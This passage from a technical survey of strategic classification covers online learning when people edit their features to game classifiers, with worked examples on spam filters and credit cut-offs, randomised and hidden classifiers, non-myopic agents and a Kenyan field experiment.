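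Cohen and colleagues get close to this limit with an algorithm that uses only altered features. It runs weighted copies of Littlestone's algorithm and delivers a message if copies with at least 1/(2(Δ + 1)) of the total weight would deliver it. When it blocks a wanted message, the right classifier must deliver some version of that message, but the learner doesn't know which. It therefore splits each copy that blocked every version into one new copy per version, each trained as if that version should be delivered. The algorithm makes at most on the order of Ldim × Δ log Δ mistakes. In 2026, Hutton and colleagues still give this as the best known deterministic bound in terms of Ldim and Δ, so a gap of a factor of log Δ remains open.

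When messages arrive at random, a learner can deliver all of them during a training phase. Senders then have no reason to edit their messages, so the learner sees their true features. The spam it delivers in this phase is not counted as a mistake, but in the online setting it is.

All of these guarantees need Δ or some other measure of the problem to be finite. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a class that is learnable from random examples if people don't respond to the classifier but not if they do, even when the costs of editing are very simple. Such a class has no finite mistake bound against a worst-case selector either. Classes with enough geometric structure stay learnable when people respond.

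### The same star against a hostile manipulator

If the manipulator wants to cause errors rather than get mail delivered, a learner can avoid all mistakes on the star. Filter 7 already misclassifies untagged wanted mail, and it now also fails on wanted mail with tag 7, because the manipulator could strip the tag. No filter in H is robustly right on any wanted message, so a realizable sequence can contain only spam, and a learner that blocks everything makes no mistakes. The adversarial Littlestone dimension that Ashkezari defined is 0 here.

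| Assumption about the ten-tag star | Mistakes the selector can force |
|---|---|
| Nobody edits | 1 |
| Senders want delivery, and the learner sees true features before committing | 1 |
| Senders want delivery, and the learner sees features only afterwards | 9 |
| The manipulator wants errors | 0 |

The hostile manipulator has the lowest mistake bound because the worst-case model counts so few sequences as realizable. The mail that forces nine mistakes is agnostic in that model. If the selector keeps sending untagged wanted messages, every filter in H has a robust loss of 1 in every round, so OPT equals T and a bound on regret relative to OPT does not usefully limit the number of mistakes. The bounds of 0 and 9 therefore apply to different streams of mail and cannot be compared directly.

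Ashkezari's learner also sees the clean message after each round, but that doesn't explain the gap, because a strategic learner with the same information would still make nine mistakes.

### A Perceptron that goes round in circles

Bounds that depend on Δ don't help with linear classifiers when users can move a short distance in any direction, because each point then has infinitely many neighbours. Learners rely on a margin instead. Suppose some weight vector w\* gives every positive example's true features x a score w\*·x of at least 1 and every negative example's a score of at most −1. Every true point is then at least 1/|w\*| from the boundary w\*·x = 0. The Perceptron accepts x if w·x is at least 0, and after a mistake it adds x to w if x was positive or subtracts it if x was negative. If no user alters their features, it makes at most R²|w\*|² mistakes, where R is the length of the longest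 feature vector.

*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of three applicants on whom the standard perceptron never stops making mistakes. A at (−1, 0) and C at (−0.5, −1) will default, and B at (0, −1) will repay. Each will move as far as 0.5 to be accepted.

| Round | Weights | Applicant | Report | Decision | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | A | (−1, 0) | accept, wrong | (1, 0) |
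| 2 | (1, 0) | B | (0, −1) | accept, right | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | C | (0, −1) | accept, wrong | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | B | (0, −1) | reject, wrong | (1, 0) |

If B and C keep taking turns, rounds 3 and 4 repeat forever. The learner sees the same point, (0, −1), with opposite labels, although the true points are separable. The weights (1, 0.5) would make no errors, because B can reach the line they define and the other two can't. The usual extension of the Perceptron, which lets the line miss the origin, doesn't solve the problem.

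Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues make two changes. First, the learner accepts only scores w·x/|w| of at least α, the farthest anyone will move. Second, when it wrongly accepts someone whose reported features lie exactly on the new boundary, it shifts those features back by α, opposite to w, before using them to update.

Applicants move no further than they have to, so anyone beyond the line is where they started, and anyone who moved is exactly on it. The learner can't tell how far a defaulter on the line has come. If it assumes the full α, the corrected point is never nearer to acceptance than the true one, and w\* still classifies it correctly. A wrongly rejected repayer hasn't moved at all, so that report needs no correction. The usual proof then goes through. Each mistake raises w·w\* by at least 1 and |w|² by at most (R + α)², and both can hold for only

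(R + α)²|w\*|²

mistakes. For the three applicants, the shortest w\* is (4, −1), which gives a limit of 21 mistakes without editing and 44 with it. In fact the repaired learner makes one. After round 1 its line is at a score of 0.5, which B can just reach and the others can't.

This works because applicants move straight towards the line. If some features are harder to change than others, they change whichever one raises their score most for the effort, which may not move them in the direction of w\*. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues handle this by assuming that a higher value of any feature is a good sign, resetting negative weights to zero, and adjusting the weights slightly when two features tie. The bound becomes (1 + (d + 1)(R + α)²)|w\*|² for d features, where α is now the furthest anyone will move any single feature.

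### Fewer mistakes, but still manipulation

A learner can stop making mistakes while people go on editing. Suppose A arrives first, as before, and after that only a reliable applicant at (0, 1). The repaired Perceptron has weights (1, 0) and a line at 0.5, so this applicant has to move 0.5 each time to be accepted. The learner updates only after mistakes and makes no more of them, so its weights stay the same. Weights of (1, 1) with the same raised line would accept the applicant without editing.

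Shen and colleagues show that the strategic Perceptron can cause infinitely many manipulations, and so may never reach the classifier with the widest margin on the true features. Their main alternative corrects the reported features for possible manipulation, much as the strategic Perceptron does, and finds the widest-margin classifier for all the corrected points so far, without waiting for a mistake. They prove finite bounds on both its mistakes and the manipulations it causes. Under their assumptions, if applicants arrive at random, the learner also converges to the widest-margin classifier for the true features, even though it never sees those features directly.

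Such a guarantee can't hold for every population. C is exactly 0.5 from B, so C could also reach any line that accepted B without an edit. Where repayers and defaulters are that close together, some repayers have to edit their features to get a loan. Shen and colleagues also assume that everyone faces the same known cost per unit of distance, and they give examples in which the bounds fail if any one of their assumptions is dropped.

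The main algorithm solves an optimisation problem that grows with every applicant, so a second version reduces the computation by taking one small step per round. On data from a lending platform and on artificial data, the main algorithm generally made the fewest mistakes and caused the fewest manipulations, and the second version often beat the generalised strategic Perceptron.

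## Randomised classifiers and whether to reveal them

On the ten-tag star, a learner that doesn't randomise can err in every round, because the selector works out the next filter in advance and picks a message to beat it. Drawing the filter at random removes that advantage, because the selector has to pick the message before the draw, even if it knows the probabilities.

Suppose again that one of the ten filters is perfect and that each filter delivers only mail with its own tag. The learner keeps a list of the filters that could still be the perfect one, draws one at random each round, with equal probability, and shows it to the sender. If the selector sends spam with tag 3, it gets through only if the learner has drawn filter 3, which at first has a one in ten chance. The sender gains nothing by removing the tag, whichever filter is drawn, so the learner sees tag 3 on the spam and crosses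 filter 3 off the list. If the selector sends an untagged wanted message, the sender adds the tag that the drawn filter accepts, and the message gets through. The selector's best plan against this learner is to send spam with each of the other nine tags in turn. That causes 1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2, or about 1.9, mistakes on average, compared with nine against a deterministic learner.

### Two timings

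This result depends on the sender seeing which filter the learner drew. Ahmadi and colleagues compare two timings. In both, the learner sets its probabilities and the selector sees them before choosing a case. With a hidden draw, the sender edits knowing only the probabilities, and the learner draws the filter afterwards. With an open draw, the learner draws the filter first and the sender responds to it. Only the sender's knowledge differs between the two.

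If the learner draws one of the ten filters with equal probability and hides the result, the sender of an untagged wanted message has to guess a tag, and the learner wrongly blocks nine in ten of these messages. If the learner reveals the filter before senders choose their tags, it blocks none of them. Spam with tag 3 has a one-in-ten chance of getting through either way, so revealing the filter helps honest senders and the learner without helping this spammer.

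When the draw is hidden, randomising does not protect the learner, whatever probabilities it chooses. Ahmadi and colleagues prove this on the star, without assuming that any filter is perfect. Suppose first that one edit is free, so senders move to whichever version within reach is most likely to get through. The selector then follows the same plan as against a deterministic learner, but treats a version as delivered if it gets through with probability at least one half. For example, if untagged mail gets through that often, the selector sends spam with any tag. The spammer can remove the tag, so the learner errs with probability at least one half.

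The learner's expected number of mistakes over T rounds is therefore at least T/2. As before, the best filter makes at most T/Δ, so the learner's expected total is at least Δ/2 × OPT. With 100 tags, the learner misclassifies at least half the mail in expectation, while some filter misclassifies at most 1 per cent.

Adding a cost for edits lowers the bound only to Δ/4 × OPT. An edit costs slightly more than half the value of certain delivery, so the learner can choose probabilities that give nobody a reason to edit, for example by delivering untagged mail with probability 0.75 and tagged mail with probability 0.25. Stripping a tag then raises a spammer's chance of delivery by 0.5, which is worth less than the edit costs. Even when everyone reports honestly, the selector can still send an untagged wanted message, which the learner blocks a quarter of the time, or tagged spam, which it delivers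 a quarter of the time. Lowering one of these error rates raises the other, unless the learner widens the gap between the two probabilities enough to make editing worthwhile.

The deterministic biased weighted vote already makes at most on the order of Δ × (OPT + ln|H|) mistakes. Hidden randomness can therefore improve on it by no more than a constant factor when OPT is large.

### Letting everyone in

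When the sender sees the drawn classifier before responding, the learner can achieve regret that grows more slowly than T. In the strategic setting, the learner doesn't normally see the true features, but Ahmadi and colleagues found a way to get them. The learner occasionally publishes a classifier that accepts everyone. Nobody then has a reason to edit their features, so the reported features are the true ones, and the learner can work out how every classifier in H would have done once the sender had responded to it. Each of these rounds adds at most one mistake.

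Their simplest algorithm assumes a selector that fixes the whole sequence in advance. The algorithm divides the T rounds into K blocks and accepts everyone in one randomly chosen round of each block. It scores all the classifiers on that round's case, then uses the scores to set the probabilities for the next block. The accept-everyone rounds cause up to K mistakes, and learning from only K cases adds regret on the order of T√(ln|H|/K). For a million messages and 1,000 filters, these two terms are equal at about 19,000 blocks of roughly 50 messages. Balancing them in general gives regret of order T^(2/3) × (ln|H|)^(1/3).

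Against a selector that reacts to the learner's earlier choices, the rate they proved in 2023 was of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Hutton and colleagues attribute this to the learner gathering information only from rounds in which it accepts everyone. If the learner plays such rounds with probability p, they cause about pT mistakes, and learning from so few rounds adds about √(T log|H|)/p. A smaller p reduces the first term but increases the second.

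Their 2026 algorithm lowers the regret to order √(T log|H|) by also learning from rounds in which the drawn filter blocks the message. In these rounds no edit would have got the message through, so the sender again reports the true features. These rounds supply most of the information the learner needs. Regret only compares filters with one another, so the learner can start by scoring every filter as if it would deliver the message, then correct the scores of only those filters that would block every version the sender could produce.

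Let q be the total probability that the learner gives to those filters, so that with probability q it draws one of them and sees the true features. If q is large, the learner gets this information often, and if q is small, the missing information concerns filters it rarely uses, so a noisy estimate does little harm. To keep the estimates bounded, the learner still accepts everyone in some rounds, but only in a share √(log|H|/T) of them.

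With a million messages and 1,000 filters, the algorithm lets everything in about 2,600 times. Leaving out constants, the new regret bound is also about 2,600, compared with about 67,000 for the 2023 bound. The new rate matches the best possible rate when nobody edits their messages, so later algorithms can improve it only by a constant factor.

The improvement requires the learner to find out the labels of cases it rejects, which a lender cannot do. The slower 2023 algorithm also works for loans, because it learns only from rounds in which it accepts everyone, and in those rounds a lender sees both the true features and whether each borrower repays.

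### Why the faster rate needs classifiers outside H

The accept-everyone classifier is usually not in H, and Hutton and colleagues show that a learner confined to H cannot always match the new rate. Put in terms of mail, their construction has 1,000 tags and 1,000 spam templates, and template i can carry any tag except tag i. Filter i again delivers only mail with tag i. The selector secretly chooses one template, say number 7, and sends it in every round. Only filter 7 blocks it, because the template can carry every other filter's tag.

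If the learner uses filter 20, the spam arrives with tag 20, so the learner can rule out only template 20. Guessing this way, it makes about 500 mistakes on average before it tries filter 7. A learner that lets everything in once sees the bare template and makes a single mistake.

This adds a term proportional to |H| that no learner confined to H can always avoid. The term exceeds √(T log|H|) when T is below |H|²/log|H|, about 145,000 rounds for 1,000 filters. Over much longer sequences it becomes negligible, and a learner confined to H can also get close to the optimal rate.

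### When some classifier is perfect

For realizable sequences, Hutton and colleagues mix two simple strategies. The learner keeps a list of filters that could still be perfect and flips a biased coin each round.

1. With a small probability p, it lets everything in, sees the true features, and strikes out every filter on the list that would have erred.
2. Otherwise, it draws a filter from the list, with equal probabilities, and leaves the list unchanged.

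Suppose a share δ of the listed filters would err on the selector's message. A filter drawn at random then errs with probability δ, and an accept-everyone round removes a share δ of the list. The selector can therefore make the random draw risky only by sending messages that would also shorten the list quickly.

The bound follows from adding this up over all rounds. On average, each round lowers the logarithm of the list's length by at least pδ, and the total fall cannot exceed ln|H|, since the perfect filter always stays on the list. The values of δ therefore add up to at most ln|H|/p on average, which limits the mistakes from random draws. The accept-everyone rounds add at most pT, so the expected total is at most

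pT + ln|H|/p,

which equals 2√(T ln|H|) when p = √(ln|H|/T).

Unlike the deterministic bounds, this one does not depend on Δ. With 1,000 filters, Δ = 100 and 5,000 messages, the bound is about 370 mistakes, compared with 705 for the biased majority vote. But it grows with T and the biased vote's bound doesn't, so the biased vote has the better guarantee after about 18,000 messages. For infinite classes, a similar method that randomises among weighted copies of Littlestone's algorithm makes at most on the order of √(T·d·log Δ) mistakes, where d is the Littlestone dimension.

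Some growth with T is unavoidable. Hutton and colleagues prove this by returning to the tags and templates, this time with a selector that punishes learners for using filters outside H. The selector sees the learner's probabilities before it chooses a message. If the learner gives a total probability of about 1/√T or more to filters that would deliver a bare template, the selector sends a different spam message, which can turn into any template but cannot carry a tag. Every filter in H blocks this message, so the learner risks a mistake and learns nothing about the hidden template. Two similar traps punish the use of other filters outside H. The selector sends the hidden template only when the learner avoids all three traps.

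The learner can keep taking the risk, at a cost of about √T mistakes over T rounds, or go back to guessing one tag at a time, at a cost of about Δ. With d independent copies of this problem, every learner makes at least on the order of

min{√(T·d), d·Δ}

mistakes. Once T exceeds d·Δ², the smaller term is d·Δ, which is also the order of the lower bound for deterministic learners. For Δ = 100 and d = 5, this happens at 50,000 rounds, after which neither kind of learner can guarantee fewer than on the order of 500 mistakes. The best deterministic algorithm known comes within a factor of log Δ of that. On easier problems randomness can keep its advantage, as it does on the ten-tag star, where the average of 1.9 mistakes against nine holds however long the sequence is.

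### Randomness that discourages editing

In these algorithms, randomness makes the learner's choices harder for the selector to predict. It can also give the manipulator less reason to edit. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with no selector. Half of all applicants are unqualified and have a feature value of 1, and the other half are qualified and have a value of 2. Changing a 1 into a 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth.

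No fixed rule is right more than half the time. If the rule accepts only 2s, the unqualified applicants all become 2s, so it accepts everyone and is right for only half of them. Refusing everyone is also right for only half. A random rule can do better by accepting every 2 and accepting each 1 with probability one half. Becoming a 2 then raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by one half, which is exactly the cost of the change, so nobody has a reason to change. The rule is right for all the qualified applicants and, on average, half the unqualified ones, an accuracy of 75 per cent.

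The gain disappears if applicants see the draw. Unqualified applicants would then change their features whenever the drawn rule accepted only 2s, and everyone would be accepted. In the earlier game with lenient and strict filters, the learner likewise benefited only if the spammer didn't know which filter the learner had drawn. But on the ten-tag star, the learner is better off showing the draw, because honest senders need to know which tag to add.

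Braverman and Garg also count what editing costs qualified applicants. They prove that, for a single feature and costs that meet a few simple conditions, some rule under which nobody edits maximises accuracy minus that cost.

As with the announced mixture of lenient and strict filters, the institution has a reason to abandon such a rule once people have responded to it. Braverman and Garg prove this for every randomised rule that is more accurate than all fixed rules. They also note that the law may require identical applicants to get identical outcomes, and that one college among many has little reason to randomise for the benefit of the whole market. They suggest making the features noisier instead, and give examples where this makes a fixed rule more accurate. A regulator may find it easier to restrict what an institution can see than to make it ignore what it has seen.

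Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the one-shot argument to any number of features and any class of classifiers. If the learner announces the probabilities and keeps each draw hidden, its best mixture is never less accurate than its best single classifier, because a single classifier is also a mixture. They tested equal mixtures of two decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, on real data with simulated editing. As they varied how hard editing was, the mixtures were more accurate than the best single tree by up to 13 percentage points on card fraud, 8 on credit and 15 on housing. The advantage vanished when editing was so hard that nobody did it or so easy that everybody could.

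### Why the gains and the lower bounds are compatible

Ahmadi and colleagues point out that their lower bound covers the kind of rule that Braverman and Garg recommend. The rule that delivers untagged mail with probability 0.75 and tagged mail with probability 0.25 gives nobody a reason to edit, but the selector still causes errors a quarter of the time. The two results differ in who chooses the cases and in how good the best fixed classifier is.

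In Braverman and Garg's example, applicants arrive at random and the best fixed rule errs on half of them. The mixture errs on a quarter, so its expected Stackelberg regret over T rounds is −T/4. If a selector sent only unqualified applicants, the mixture would err on half of them and a rule that refused everyone would never err, so the mixture's regret would be T/2.

On the star, the best fixed filter errs in at most one round in Δ, so discouraging edits can reduce errors only slightly. The hard part for the learner is finding that filter while the selector picks messages that conceal it. The one-shot results concern the lowest error rate a learner can reach when it knows the population, and the online results concern the extra errors it makes while learning when it doesn't.

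### Keeping the classifier secret

A learner can also create uncertainty without randomising, by keeping a fixed classifier secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that trains its classifier assuming applicants will see it, and then hides it. Applicants estimate the classifier from the outcomes of people they know, and respond to that estimate. The "price of opacity" is the classifier's error rate when it is hidden minus its error rate when it is public.

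A small error in the estimate can have a large effect. The lender from an earlier section sets a cut-off of 680 because people with true scores from 640 to 679 will repay and can raise their scores by up to 40 points. If applicants guess one point too low, at 679, everyone who edits stops there and the lender rejects them all. If they guess one point too high, at 681, only those at 640 give up, because they would need 41 points, and everyone else still gets a loan.

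In the model of Ghalme and colleagues, hiding the classifier can turn acceptances into rejections but never the reverse. If most of the people affected are qualified, accuracy falls. They also prove that hiding the classifier increases error, which they call a positive "price of opacity", whenever the share of people whose outcome changes is more than twice the public classifier's error rate. The changes can correct no more errors than the public classifier made, so more than half of them must be new errors.

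They tested this on 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper, again with simulated editing. Hiding the classifier raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few outcomes, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few outcomes, the hidden classifier wrongly rejected about half of the qualified ones. Applicants with few connections on the platform had less to learn from, so secrecy especially disadvantaged them.

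Keeping the classifier secret can also help the firm, and the firm in this study did not try to predict what applicants would believe. A firm that does predict this can gain from secrecy for a while. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the learner partially discloses its classifier by publishing several candidates that include the real one. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the learner publishes a range of classifiers, privately chooses one of them, and trains the real classifier and the range together.

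Geary and Gouk tested how long such an advantage lasts when applicants share their outcomes, with 5 per cent of the reports wrong. At first, a hidden tree did at least as well as their published mixture. On the card fraud data, its accuracy fell below the mixture's within about 100 shared outcomes, as applicants worked out which tree it was. The mixture's advantage lasted because an applicant who knows the exact probabilities still cannot predict the next draw. With published ranges like those of Hikri and Rosenfeld, the advantage also faded once applicants could tell the candidate classifiers apart, though when editing was easy they had to probe the classifier deliberately.

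### Senders who know only past classifiers

Shao and colleagues return to a model with a selector and ask how much secrecy harms a learner that is still learning. The classifier changes over time, and senders see only earlier versions. They respond to a weighted average of those versions, in which each version has γ times the weight of the one after it. If γ is close to 0, senders consider almost only the latest version they have seen, and if it is close to 1, they consider nearly the whole history. The model assumes that the learner does not randomise and that some classifier in H is perfect.

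When senders see the current classifier, the best mistake bound in terms of d and the largest number of versions open to any one message is of the order of their product, apart from logarithmic factors. When senders see only past classifiers, the bound that Shao and colleagues prove is larger by a factor of up to about

k_in/(1 − γ),

where k_in is the largest number of different messages that can turn into the same one. With k_in = 10 and γ = 0.9, the factor is 100. Their algorithms can also hold mistakes to the order of |H|, which is the better guarantee when H is small.

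The factor k_in appears because a blocked message may no longer show its true features. Senders leave a message unedited if they know that the current filter blocks every version of it. If they rely on an old filter, they may edit it anyway, and the learner then has to consider every message that could have been edited into the one it blocked. The accept-everyone device would fail similarly, because senders who did not know that the filter was accepting everyone would keep editing.

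The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because senders are slow to forget old filters. Suppose a sender can choose between two versions of a message, and the learner, after long accepting only the first, discovers that it should accept only the second. Senders keep choosing the first version until the new filter makes up more than half of their average, which takes seven rounds if γ is 0.9 and 69 if γ is 0.99. The selector can send such a sender in each of these rounds, and the learner errs every time even though it is already using the perfect filter. If senders could see the current filter, the learner would make only one mistake on this problem.

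Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable, but they use a different problem for each, so the worst case may be smaller than the product of the two.

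## What happens to the guarantees when the model of the manipulator is wrong

The Stackelberg model assumes that people see the current classifier, and the learner's mistake bound grows when senders see only old filters. The model also assumes that the learner knows which changes each person can make, that people care only about the current decision and compute their best response correctly, that their changes do not affect their true labels, and that everyone wants to be accepted. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

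### When the learner does not know what people can change

A provider that is unsure which edits senders can make should list too many and not too few. Ahmadi and colleagues let the learner work with an assumed graph Ĝ that contains every real edit and perhaps some that nobody can make. A modified version of their weighted biased vote then makes at most

e(Δ(Ĝ) + 2)(ln|H| + OPT)

mistakes, where Δ(Ĝ) is the degree of the assumed graph and OPT still counts the best filter's errors against the real edits. With 1,000 filters, one of them perfect, the bound is about 225 if the learner assumes ten edits per message. It is about 1,915 if the learner assumes a hundred, even if senders really have only ten.

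The modification applies when the learner blocks a wanted message. With an oversized graph, the learner may block such a message while accepting some listed version that the sender cannot produce. The learner therefore considers only the listed versions that it would have blocked. These include every version the sender could have produced, since otherwise the message would have got through. Any filter that blocks all of them would also have wrongly blocked the message, so the learner lowers its weight.

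A learner can fail badly if its list of possible edits is too short. For example, a learner that assumes nobody can edit evaluates filters on the messages as reported, and on the ten-tag star this makes it discard the perfect filter.

A list of possible manipulation models protects the learner only if the list is reasonably short. In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) give each person a private reach that the learner never observes. In their main setting, people can move anywhere within a ball around their true features, and the radius differs from person to person. For some classes H of classifiers, an adversary who chooses the people can then force |H| − 1 mistakes, which is as bad as trying the classifiers one by one, even if the learner randomises and sees the true features after each round.

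Randomising slows the selector down. In this construction, the learner has about a 1 in |H| chance of a mistake each round until it finds the right classifier, and it learns only from its mistakes. With 1,000 classifiers, the formula guarantees all 999 mistakes with 95 per cent probability only after about 50 million rounds.

This is compatible with the result for oversized graphs. In the simplest version of the construction, a graph that covers everyone's possible reach is a star with one leaf per classifier. Its degree is |H|, so the bound for the assumed graph is no better than |H| either.

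The learner can avoid most of these mistakes if it sees the true features before it commits and each person can reach any point within a ball around their true features. Suppose a lender knows that an applicant's true score is 620 but not how far she can raise it, and has seven candidate cut-offs from 630 to 690. It uses the middle one, 660. If it rejects her and she would have repaid, she could not raise her score by 40 points, so 660 and the three higher cut-offs are wrong. If it approves her and she defaults, 660 and the three lower ones are wrong. Each mistake removes at least half the list, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, the same bound as Halving without manipulation. Shao and colleagues call this method Strategic Halving.

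The method needs a ranking of classifiers from easiest to hardest to reach. When one person can change only income and another only address, no such ranking exists. Mistakes can then grow in proportion to |H|, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the learner sees the true features first. In the proof, everyone has the same true features, so seeing them gives the learner no information.

The guarantees weaken partly because an adversary chooses who arrives. If people instead arrive at random, each can change their features only within a ball, and the learner sees their true features afterwards, then on the order of log²|H|/ε examples are enough for an error rate of ε. In Ashkezari's result, the guarantee worsens by only a logarithmic factor even against a hostile manipulator, provided the learner has a short list of candidate manipulation sets.

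### Senders who think ahead

In the earlier game with lenient and strict filters, a spammer gains 2 from each disguised message that the lenient filter delivers and nothing from plain spam. Suppose the provider tries the lenient filter on ten of this spammer's messages. If any spam gets through, the provider switches permanently to the strict filter. Otherwise it keeps the lenient one. A spammer who considers only the current message disguises all ten and earns nothing afterwards. A patient spammer sends plain spam during the trial and disguises everything after it.

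Whether the spammer benefits from waiting until after the trial to disguise its messages depends on the discount factor γ, the value today of a gain of 1 that arrives one message later. With γ = 0.95, the gains the spammer gives up during the trial are worth 16 and the later gains are worth 24. If the provider uses the strict filter for another ten messages before acting on the result, the later gains are worth only 14, so the spammer does better to disguise its messages from the start.

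Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, build a general method on this delay. They measure an agent's patience by T_γ = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future rounds that matter to it. If the learner ignores the last D rounds when choosing its action, an agent's behaviour today cannot affect it until D rounds later. If payoffs are at most 1 per round, everything after that is worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) to the agent. A delay of

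D = T_γ ln(T_γ/ε)

rounds brings that value down to ε, so the agent never gives up more than ε today in order to mislead the learner. For ε = 0.01, the delay is 70 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 922 if γ is 0.99.

The learner still has to cope with responses that are slightly worse than the spammer's best response. For classification, Haghtalab and colleagues use the linear model and random-nudge method of Dong and colleagues, and also assume that editing costs curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola. Under this assumption, a spammer who gives up at most ε in payoff reports features close to the best response, so the learner's loss barely changes.

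To create the delay, the learner runs D copies of the method and gives each copy every D-th message. Each copy has regret of order √d · (T/D)^(3/4), where d is the number of features, so all D copies have total regret of order √d · D^(1/4) · T^(3/4). The manipulator's patience therefore increases the regret by a factor of about T_γ^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. This factor is 1.8 for γ = 0.9 and 10 for γ = 0.9999.

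This drawback is modest, but the learner must know γ. Haghtalab and colleagues handle an unknown γ for security games and for pricing, but not for classification. Their proof also needs a loss that changes gradually with the reported features, so it doesn't cover a loss that counts wrong approvals and rejections. Delay also makes the learner slower to react to real changes in the mail, although by the argument of Zrnic and colleagues, this slowness makes it the leader.

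A patient manipulator can exploit a learner that takes no such precaution. Earlier work on repeated games with finitely many actions showed that a player who knows the opponent's no-regret algorithm can earn more than the best one-shot commitment would, by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best plan's. This holds for a broad family of learners that give little probability to actions with a much worse record, including those based on multiplicative weights.

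The proof starts from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are linked. In the constructed game, the planner must spend rounds activating a point before collecting a reward from it. If the planner activates linked points, the learner switches to actions that limit the reward.

The theorem gives the learner little protection, because it concerns the best plan in the hardest games, whereas the spammer in the trial only had to send plain spam for ten messages. A learner is safer against a hostile manipulator. In a zero-sum game, no plan can earn the manipulator more than the value of the game plus the learner's regret, so a no-regret algorithm is a defence. Low regret sets no such limit when the two sides' interests conflict only partly. These results are about general games, and nobody has yet worked out what they imply for a spam filter that learns from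 edited mail.

### People who respond imperfectly

If applicants responded exactly to a credit cut-off of 650 and could raise their scores by up to 40 points, nobody would score from 610 to 649 and many would score exactly 650. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* points out that real data seldom look like this. American credit scores from 2003 appear smoothly distributed, even though lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for prime-rate loans. Lenders also used other information and different cut-offs, which would blur any spike. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to buy fake reviews to get just over a rounding point, but a study of the ratings found no significant jump there.

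Until 2012, scores on New York's high school exit exams bunched just above the pass marks because the teachers who graded the exams adjusted the scores. After reforms largely ended this practice, the bunching disappeared, although students still had strong reasons to pass. The assumption of exact best response therefore fit the teachers, who knew the cut-off and controlled the marks, much better than it fit the students.

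The usual generalisations of the manipulator model do not help much. Letting costs differ between people changes who edits their features but not where they stop. If people respond only approximately, they may overshoot the cut-off but never fall short of it.

The effect of a wrong model of the manipulator depends on how the learner sets its rule. In the earlier lending example with scores from 0 to 1, if a share p of applicants never edit, the cut-off of 0.6 misclassifies p × 10 per cent of all applicants and remains the best cut-off until p reaches half. A lender that chose its rule in advance therefore loses accuracy gradually as p grows, but one that keeps retraining is more exposed, since even a few non-editors stop its cut-off from settling.

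Wrongly assuming exact responses also makes it harder for qualified applicants to be accepted. The paper considers all models in which nobody spends more on editing than acceptance is worth and nobody loses from a lower cut-off. For a single score and under mild conditions, the exact model gives the highest optimal cut-off of these models, and so the highest cost for qualified applicants.

The proposed repair is to model responses as noisy, with each person responding perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Individual errors then smooth out the spike, a locally stable classifier exists even if some people never edit, and the optimal cut-off is lower. A lender can estimate the size of the errors and the costs from information about individuals, without trying out classifiers on the public. But the model describes a fixed population, so it does not protect against a selector who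 sends only the people who misjudge the rule.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran an experiment on gaming with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Kenyan lenders use apps that compute credit scores from phone use. The researchers built a similar app, which participants could keep for about 16 weeks, and paid them by mobile money according to what it recorded. In some weeks, chosen at random, the app offered money for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. In others it offered up to 1,000 shillings, about ten dollars, if it predicted that the user was, for example, a high earner.

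People sent about 25 more texts a week for each extra cent offered per text, but called only 0.5 more people for each cent offered per person called during working hours. Paying for missed incoming calls, which depend on what someone else does, had no statistically clear effect. People at the 90th percentile of skill found gaming 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

The researchers used these responses to estimate the cost of changing each behaviour, then fitted prediction rules that anticipate the changes. When the researchers told participants how the rules worked, the predictive performance of standard rules fell by an average of 23 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for the adjusted rules. This is the best direct evidence that modelling self-interest improves predictions with real people.

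Some of the rules had little predictive power to lose. Before any incentives, rules with three variables explained 62 per cent of the variation in overall phone activity, but only 1.8 per cent in income and 0.4 per cent in intelligence test scores. The 23 and 8 per cent figures also come from the 2020 version of a paper that the researchers have since revised, most recently as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

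The participants' responses were far from exact. *Alternative Microfoundations* notes that those who saw the rule's weights tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but with wide variation, while those who did not see them often moved in the wrong direction.

The experiment did not measure how common hostile manipulators are, because the researchers supplied the motive by paying for favourable predictions. It also did not test a learner that updates after every case. Other field studies that Björkegren and colleagues cite measure how much gaming occurs without comparing defences. When a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. After local officials in Colombia learned the formula for a welfare programme, the resulting manipulation was worth 7 per cent of the national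 health and social security budget.

### Changes that make people better

The models so far assume that changing one's features never changes the true label, but someone who takes a budgeting course to get a loan may become more likely to repay it. Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026), in *Online Learning with Improving Agents*, study the opposite extreme, in which the label depends on the features after the change. A selector still picks the people, and the learner sees each person's original features before choosing a classifier.

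In this model a learner can always limit its mistakes to the Littlestone dimension of H. It can run an ordinary online algorithm on the original features and publish a rule that accepts either those exact features or nothing. Nobody then gains by changing their features, so nobody does, and the learner errs only when the ordinary algorithm would have.

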